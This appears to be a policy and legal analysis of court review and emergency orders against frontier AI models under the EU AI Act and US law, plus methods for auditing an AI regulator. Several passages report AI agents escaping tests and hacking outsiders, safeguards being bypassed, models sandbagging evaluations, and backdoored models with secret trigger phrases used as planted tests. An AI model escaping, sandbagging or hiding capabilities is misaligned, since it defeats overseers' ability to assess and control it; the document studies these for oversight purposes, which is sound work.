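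Challenging a Commission decision in court does not suspend it. The company can ask the court's president to suspend the decision under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU, but it needs a plausible case and must show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Lost revenue is rarely enough, since money can usually make up for it later. The president then weighs the company's interests against the public's.

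In 1999 the court's president refused Pfizer's request to suspend an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials had banned it because they feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people. The president held that public health outweighed Pfizer's losses. A provider that had to withdraw a model on safety grounds could expect a similar answer, although it could argue that the model may be obsolete before the court rules.

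### How closely judges examine the evidence

EU judges decide for themselves what a law means and check whether the Commission has its facts right. But when a decision depends on a complex technical or economic judgement, they overturn that judgement only for a "manifest error", not merely because they would have reached a different conclusion.

Pfizer's main case shows how much discretion this can leave. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded from the Danish evidence that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The EU banned it anyway, and in 2002 the General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld the ban. It held that the authorities could act before scientists had proved the danger, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and they could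 reject their own experts' advice only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

The Commission did worse in a case about packaging. Tetra Laval, whose Tetra Pak business dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger in 2001, predicting that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines. The General Court annulled the decision a year later. The court compared the Commission's forecasts with the market studies in the file and found, for example, that the studies did not support the growth the Commission expected in plastic packaging for milk.

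The Commission complained on appeal that the judges had substituted their own view for its expertise, but the Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2005. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The evidence had to be especially convincing because the predicted chain of cause and effect was "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

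A prediction that a model will help criminals attack hospitals concerns public safety, as in *Pfizer*, but it also depends on what people will choose to do, as in *Tetra Laval*. The Commission would be wise to prepare for the stricter review used in *Tetra Laval*. It could probably defend its view of how much risk is acceptable, but judges might well annul a decision if the Commission had ignored studies showing that rival models were just as capable. If the experts on the scientific panel thought a model was safe, the Commission could probably still act under *Pfizer*, but it would need to give them a serious scientific answer.

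This is close to what American judges do when they ask whether a decision is arbitrary. The clearest difference is that American judges usually send a flawed fine back to the agency instead of choosing a new amount.

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of the right amount, without finding that the Commission made a manifest error. In 2022 the General Court upheld most of the Commission's antitrust case about Google's Android system but cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. Judges can also annul a withdrawal order, but they cannot replace it with a milder safeguard.

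The General Court takes about a year and a half to decide an average case, but large cases take much longer. The Android ruling came more than four years after the fine. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the litigation over that fine did not end until 2024. The General Court also has a fast procedure, which it used to decide a challenge by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in eight months.

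### When the Commission does nothing

Article 265 TFEU covers unlawful inaction. The complainant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission does not respond within two months, the complainant has another two months to sue. National governments and EU institutions, including the European Parliament, can sue without a personal stake. A company or individual must show that the Commission failed to take a decision that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually.

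A challenge to the Commission's failure to take a decision can also succeed only if the Commission had a duty to take it. Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. The Commission had wanted to study the economic impact first, but the court held that this did not excuse the delay. The AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" act against a provider, which leaves courts few duties to enforce.

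The July amendment sets one firm deadline. If a national authority suspects that a company's AI system breaks the rules and asks the AI Office to investigate, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. A government could sue over a missed deadline, but it could not force the Office to investigate.

Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. In antitrust cases, complainants can also challenge the rejection of a complaint in court, but it is not yet clear whether judges will extend this right to the AI Act. Being the victim of a hack does not by itself give someone the same right to complain about a model.

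### The likely first test

The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could give the courts their first major case under these rules. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how both companies have since changed their risk assessments.

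The incidents had different causes, which could matter because a fine requires intent or negligence. OpenAI's agents escaped partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in the company's internal software. Anthropic's model was supposed to attack a simulated network, but a testing partner had misconfigured the test and given the model real internet access. A company that tests agents' hacking skills should expect them to look for unknown flaws, which may weaken the excuse that the flaw was unknown.

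The companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not cover testing. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that this exemption is narrow and does not cover research aimed at products. Article 2(8) helps the companies more because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Even Pistillo, who thinks the Act generally covers models that companies use internally, accepts that testing before such use arguably falls outside it.

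Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who takes the companies' side. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent went into service by escaping from a test. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This policy is sensible but hard to find in the text, because the testing exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model was already on the market or in service, not on whether the test harmed anyone. Article 2(8) does deny the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident well.

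The Commission would have a stronger case if it treated the escapes as evidence of a wider failure. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. If a company already sold the model that escaped, or released it later, the Commission could argue that the company's risk assessment was inadequate. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Pistillo notes that the code calls for risk assessment throughout development.

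Timing could also cause trouble for the Commission. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duties had already applied for a year, but EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission may therefore need to show that the failings continued into August, or that a company later gave it misleading answers.

The judges would not defer to the Commission on the scope of the exemption, because that is a question of law. But they interpret an EU law in light of its purpose, so the Commission can argue that a law meant to control systemic risk should cover a model that hacks outsiders.

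A ruling may be years away. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X in its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. At that pace, an investigation that opened in January would lead to a fine in early 2029, and the General Court might not rule until the early 2030s. A company could bring the question to court sooner by challenging a binding demand for information or access to a model. If OpenAI and Anthropic offer commitments that satisfy the Commission, the courts may never rule on the exemption in these cases.

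## Court review of orders that stop a model

European judges may not rule on an AI model for years, but the US government has already used export-control law to force two of the most capable models off the market. Customers lost access for 19 days in June 2026 before the government let the models return. A bill now before Congress would create a power meant for such emergencies. Under either law, a restriction could end before a court had time to rule on it.

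### The restrictions of summer 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a very similar order because he worried it would stifle innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the only substantive difference was that the earlier version allowed 90 days.

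The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing for AI models, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, covers only what "this section" authorises, so it did not limit officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those laws to impose a licence requirement on a single company.

His letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details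 of the security concern. Press reports traced the concern to another US company, which had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. That day another developer, apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, said it was releasing its next models only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. It had told the government who the partners were and expected a broader release within weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both events. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and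 Fable models*. Access returned the next day.

### The legal basis and the routes of appeal

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department regularly sends similar private letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

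The government explained little in public and did not announce the letter or its legal basis when it acted. An unnamed official, quoted in the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), said the models had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take several weeks. This is a sensible reason for a short delay, because a model that finds unknown flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them. Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal argument but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis.

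The legal argument had larger problems. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that giving someone remote access to software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected that the same method of bypassing safeguards worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not act against. That objection is weaker if Mythos can do much more damage than GPT-5.5 once its safeguards fail, but a court would normally expect an agency to explain why it treated the two models differently.

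Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop dangerous models. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, it asked for a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

Any of these objections would have been hard to bring before a judge. Congress exempted decisions under the export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the statute, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. The department's regulations also allow an appeal to an under secretary, who in this case was a subordinate of the man who signed the letter. The under secretary need only decide within a "reasonable time", and the restriction normally stays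 in force during the appeal.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Once he withdrew the letter, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur for the same party, and the Supreme Court has held that even two years can be too short. An 18-day restriction would easily meet the first condition, but Legion would also have to show that it was likely to face another restriction.

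A court would have even less to review with GPT-5.6, because officials had only made a request. TechTarget questioned whether early access under the June order would be voluntary for companies that want government contracts. Such a company may well agree to a delay that it could have defeated in court.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts is better evidence of how American judges treat urgent measures against an AI company. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with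 it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The statutes have different review procedures, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also found the designation arbitrary and outside the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract.

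Lin's ruling on due process matters most for emergency orders. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to its models once the department had installed them, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim. If officials had told the company about their concern first, it could have corrected the mistake. Lin accepted that the government may act before hearing from a company when the danger is urgent, just as it may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But officials had to show a particular need for haste, and they could not, because the department tested each new Claude model itself and decided when to install it.

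Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

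The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, was more receptive to this argument. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported the majority's view that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter under this statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026),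 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions was a risk the law covers.

The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the first statute, but the two courts gave very different weight to a prior hearing. According to Anthropic's later petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority considered the missing procedure harmless because it would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may be true when both sides agree on the facts and disagree about who should control the model's use, but it is less convincing when the supposed danger depends on a technical fact that the company knows and the government has wrong. Most orders to stop a model would probably depend on such facts, for example how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do.

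For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government looked likely to appeal Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence.

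Both courts moved fast by normal standards. Lin issued her first order less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. The appeals court took four weeks to refuse the emergency request and more than six months to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. Mythos and Fable were offline for 19 days, which would have been just long enough for a first ruling as quick as Lin's, but too short for one from the appeals court or for a final judgment.

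### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending risk that the model will help cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This paragraph describes the text of 22 July. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since put forward a revised version, so the details may have changed.

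The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing. A final order would require a full written finding, with facts and reasons.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and both sides use nearly all the time the bill allows.

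| Date | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect | On service |
| 4 March | The Secretary sends Congress the order and its preliminary basis | 3 days after issuing it |
| 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 10 April | The Secretary decides, after the hearing | 30 days after receiving the application |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses, at most 45 days after service |
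| 15 April | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | Only after a final order |
| 25 April | The court has set a schedule for the case | 10 days after the lawsuit |
| 13 July | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

The provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the Secretary's decision, whichever comes first, so the developer could shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing immediately. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and is entitled to an answer within 14 days.

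Under the bill, only the district court in Washington could review a final order, and its ruling could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The district court would have to act quickly but would have no deadline for ruling, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges can normally suspend a government decision when the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, but the bill lets the court suspend an order only if it "determines" that the order fails this legal test. If judges read this clause literally, they could not protect a developer until they had practically decided the case.

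The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could challenge each renewal in court. The Energy Department has used similar 90-day emergency orders since May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open after its planned closing date. The D.C. Circuit struck one down and refused on 4 December 2026 to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). Judges are evidently willing to overturn emergency orders, but repeated renewals can keep a restriction in force for a long time before that happens.

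### Orders that no court would review

With a narrow exception for constitutional claims, no court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final order. If the Secretary lifted the provisional order or let it lapse, there would be no final order and so no case. The usual exception for disputes that end too soon to be litigated would not help, because Congress would have taken away the court's power to hear the matter.

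If section 8 had been law last June, Lutnick could have stopped Mythos and Fable with a provisional order on the 12th. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing that evening, he could have waited until 12 July to decide. If he had then lifted the order on 30 June, the day he actually lifted the export controls, no court could have ruled on whether the order was justified. The public might not have seen the order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

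The Secretary could not issue the same provisional order again without "materially different" facts. But researchers often find new ways around a model's safeguards, which could supply such facts, and unless a final order followed, no court could check whether the facts were different enough.

A developer could not get a ruling on whether a provisional order was lawful by ignoring it, because the court enforcing the order would have no power to consider that question. The developer would risk a penalty of up to $10 million per violation for each day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 provides no compensation to a developer whose model turns out to have been safe.

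The exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. Anthropic won in California on a different kind of claim, that officials had used their powers to punish it for its speech. A developer that thought a provisional order was retaliation might have to wait for a final order before a court would hear its claim, and the final order might never come. Judges might still hear the claim sooner, since the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court.

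Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the developer could go to court immediately. But a future Secretary could cite the danger of models reaching foreign military intelligence services, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that section 8 did not apply. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

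Defenders of section 8 can reply that speed matters in an emergency. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals could do serious damage within hours, and a judge who wrongly restored access could not undo it. Section 8 would also give developers more procedural protection than Anthropic got in June. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order, describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, and hold a hearing on request. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office stresses that the Secretary must justify the order at that hearing and lift it once the risk has passed. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, so a committee could question the Secretary long before a court could.

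This is a good argument for letting the Secretary act before a judge rules, but not for preventing a judge from ruling afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, had to receive an answer within five days, and could take a refusal to court. Section 8 gives the Secretary 30 days to answer and then allows a lawsuit only if the Secretary chooses to make the order final.

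Congress could close most of the gap by letting a developer sue once its hearing or the provisional order had ended, while keeping the order in force in the meantime. Mythos and Fable would probably still have been back online before any judgment. But a ruling some months later would have established whether the evidence justified the shutdown, and the next Secretary would have had to take that into account.

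## Measuring a regulator's performance, and what targets do to it

Managers and auditors, not courts, assess whether a regulator's staff are good at spotting dangerous models and whether they took sixty days over a job that needed twenty. They usually do this using numbers. Some of these are easy to collect for a frontier AI regulator, but the most important one would take centuries to collect.

### The performance cycle in US law

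The usual method is a cycle in which an agency states its goals, chooses indicators of progress and reports the results, and somebody then acts on them. Congress first required this of most federal agencies in the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. It rewrote much of the law in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which the president signed in January 2011.

Suppose Congress created a federal AI regulator as a separate agency. In the year after each presidential term began, the regulator would publish a strategic plan with "outcome-oriented" goals, such as fewer successful AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. It would set annual targets for these goals, using a "balanced set" of indicators that covered, where appropriate, customer service, efficiency, outputs and outcomes. It would have to name an official responsible for each target, explain how it would keep the data accurate,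 and later compare the results with the targets. Its managers would review progress on their top priorities every quarter.

An agency faces mild consequences for missing its targets. After one year, it must send an improvement plan to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. After two years, it must tell Congress what it will do about the problem. After three, OMB must send Congress recommendations, which can include ending the programme, but Congress need not adopt them. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012) describes the plans and reports as for Congress's "potential use", and no committee has to read them.

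OMB has itself been slow to follow the latest version of the law, the Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported in June 2026 that OMB had set new government-wide goals on time but had otherwise made limited progress. GAO had asked OMB about its plans in December and March and had received no answer by June. The 2024 act requires agencies to review whether their programmes are contributing to their goals as planned. In Federal News Network's *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance* (2026), GAO's Lori Atkinson compared going two years without a review to flying blind.

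The law applies to whole departments and independent agencies, so the Commerce Department could satisfy it without setting a single target for CAISSI.

### Choosing measures for an AI regulator

An input is what an agency uses, such as CAISI's $10 million budget. An output is what it produces, such as completed reviews. Section 1115 of title 31 of the U.S. Code defines an outcome measure as an assessment of a programme's results compared with its intended purpose. An AI regulator's main purpose is to prevent serious harm without needlessly holding back useful models. Outputs appear quickly and depend mostly on the agency's own work. Outcomes matter more, but they also depend on what companies and criminals do.

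A reasonable set of measures might look like this:

| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff who can run hacking tests (input) | Whether the regulator could do the work | Whether it does the work well |
| Median days from receiving a model to deciding (output) | How long companies wait | Whether the decisions were right |
| Share of incident reports acted on within 30 days (output) | Whether staff ignore reports | Unreported incidents, and whether the action fixed anything |
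| Share of planted dangers found (quality of output) | Skill at finding known kinds of danger | Dangers nobody thought to plant |
| Accuracy of forecasts (quality of output) | Whether staff understand the models they clear | Models they blocked, and very rare events |
| Serious incidents a year (outcome) | How much harm is happening | How much of it the regulator could have prevented |

Planted dangers would test a regulator much as undercover inspectors test airport security by carrying fake weapons through it. An outside team could train a model to hide its hacking ability unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, then submit it for review as if it were genuine. A developer would have to help, because a regulator that deals with only half a dozen companies would notice a submission from an unfamiliar one. About 25 or 30 planted models would usually be enough to distinguish a regulator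 that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%.

Auditors have tested real regulators in this way. In 2007 GAO investigators invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. The commission granted it within a month, without visiting the company. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar test of its own methods in 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did so. A count of completed reviews would not have revealed this weakness.

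Forecasts test whether staff understand what they have approved. Before clearing a model, they might estimate a 20% chance that outsiders will publicly defeat its safeguards within 90 days. An auditor can grade such estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 20% estimate would score 0.64 if the safeguards failed and 0.04 if they held, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Someone outside the agency should choose the questions, because staff could otherwise pick ones they were already sure of.

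Nobody can score a forecast about how criminals would have used a model that the regulator blocked. The Brier score is also almost useless for the rarest dangers. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 2% will score, on average, only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%.

### Why catastrophes are too rare to count

The most obvious outcome to measure is whether catastrophes become less common. But as in the earlier example of a careful and a careless regulator, ten years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one. A standard statistical calculation gives the number of years an auditor would need to tell the two apart.

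Suppose the chance of a catastrophe used to be 2% a year, and the auditor wants to know whether a new regulator has halved it. The auditor will accept at most a 5% chance of crediting a regulator that has achieved nothing, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it has happened. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

Over T years, the auditor expects 0.02T catastrophes at the old rate and 0.01T at the new one. Counts of rare, independent events are awkward to compare because larger counts vary more. Their square roots are easier to work with, since these have a standard deviation of about ½ unless the expected count is very small. To meet both standards, the gap between the two expected square roots must equal 1.645 standard deviations for the 5% test plus 0.842 for the 80% power:

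(√(0.02T) − √(0.01T)) ÷ ½ = 1.645 + 0.842

0.0828 × √T = 2.487

√T ≈ 30, so T ≈ 900 years

Over 900 years, the auditor would expect 18 catastrophes at the old rate and nine at the new one, and would credit the regulator if 11 or fewer occurred.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the auditor knows that the old rate was exactly 2%. An auditor who had to estimate that rate from data would need about 1,800 years of records from before the change and another 1,800 from after it. The calculation also assumes that each rate stays constant, although developers replace their models every few months. Combining many countries' records would not help much, since people everywhere use the same few models and a single failure could affect all of those countries.

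Even with a perfect record, the regulator would need 149 years without a catastrophe before the auditor could reject the 2% rate at the 5% level. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than a quiet year, but still weak. If the auditor began by thinking the careful and careless regulators equally likely to be in charge, a catastrophe in the first year should make the auditor only 67% confident that it was the careless one. Legislators would probably be much more confident that the regulator was careless.

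This calculation depends on the number of events, not the number of years. If a regulator cut a less serious kind of incident from 20 a year to ten, the same test would take about eleven months.

### Near misses and checks on the work itself

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, such as this summer's escapes by AI agents. Airlines and aviation regulators rely heavily on reports of near misses because crashes are rare. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, who were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration because it can suspend their licences.

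Counting near misses works only if people report them consistently. Suppose 40 agents escape in a year and companies report half of them. A good regulator then halves the number of escapes and persuades companies to report every one. The official count is 20 in both years, so an auditor looking only at the count would see no improvement. The count could even fall under a regulator that companies feared and avoided. Planted incidents or random inspections of company logs would help an auditor estimate how many escapes go unreported.

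Near misses also differ in how close they came to disaster, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that each serious event at a power plant would have gone on to damage the reactor core. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 0.6%. They could estimate this because engineers have detailed models of how a reactor accident unfolds. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how an escaped AI agent might cause a catastrophe, so estimates for AI would involve much more guesswork.

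Small accidents don't always have the same causes as large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as evidence that its plants were safe. An independent panel later found this was a mistake, because preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it judged safety by counting every chatbot that insulted a user. Cases in which an agent evaded its monitoring would be more relevant.

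An auditor can also examine the regulator's work directly, using what managers call process measures. For example, the auditor could pick some completed reviews at random and have a second team repeat the hacking tests without seeing the original scores. The auditor could also count how often managers overruled their testers and check whether they wrote down why. The US performance law allows judgements of this kind. If an agency cannot sensibly express a goal as a number, OMB can let it describe in words what a minimally effective programme and a successful one would look like.

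But staff can follow a bad procedure perfectly. If a model detects the hacking test and deliberately underperforms, both teams will get the same falsely reassuring score.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments need supervisors for these companies, meaning officials who can demand information and have wide discretion over how to use it. The paper accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability. Some of their most useful work would barely appear in the regulator's statistics. If a supervisor persuades a company over the phone to repair a weak safeguard, the statistics may show no order, fine or completed case.

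### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Companies will care most about how long a review takes. The FDA has had targets for review times since 1992, when drug companies agreed to pay fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline, which was originally 12 months for most new drugs and later ten, with six months for the "priority" drugs that offered the greatest medical advance. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

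The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) analysed 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to just over a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines, and when the deadline for other drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in their approvals moved with it.

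It is much less clear whether the rush led to worse decisions. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. They found severe safety problems in 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

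The FDA objected at once, saying that the deadlines were only guidelines, which managers could miss if they needed more time. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the study's numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline. The study put fewer than a third of its drugs in that group, so the two sides must have classified approvals differently.

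Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* lists them as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. He admitted that the study had omitted four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from nearly five to about three. The percentages amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings could change the result noticeably.

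In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied more drugs and took account of the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the paper's data contained errors and its analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for these, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both Nardinelli and Carpenter had a stake in the answer, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had written the agency's reply in 2008 and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work.

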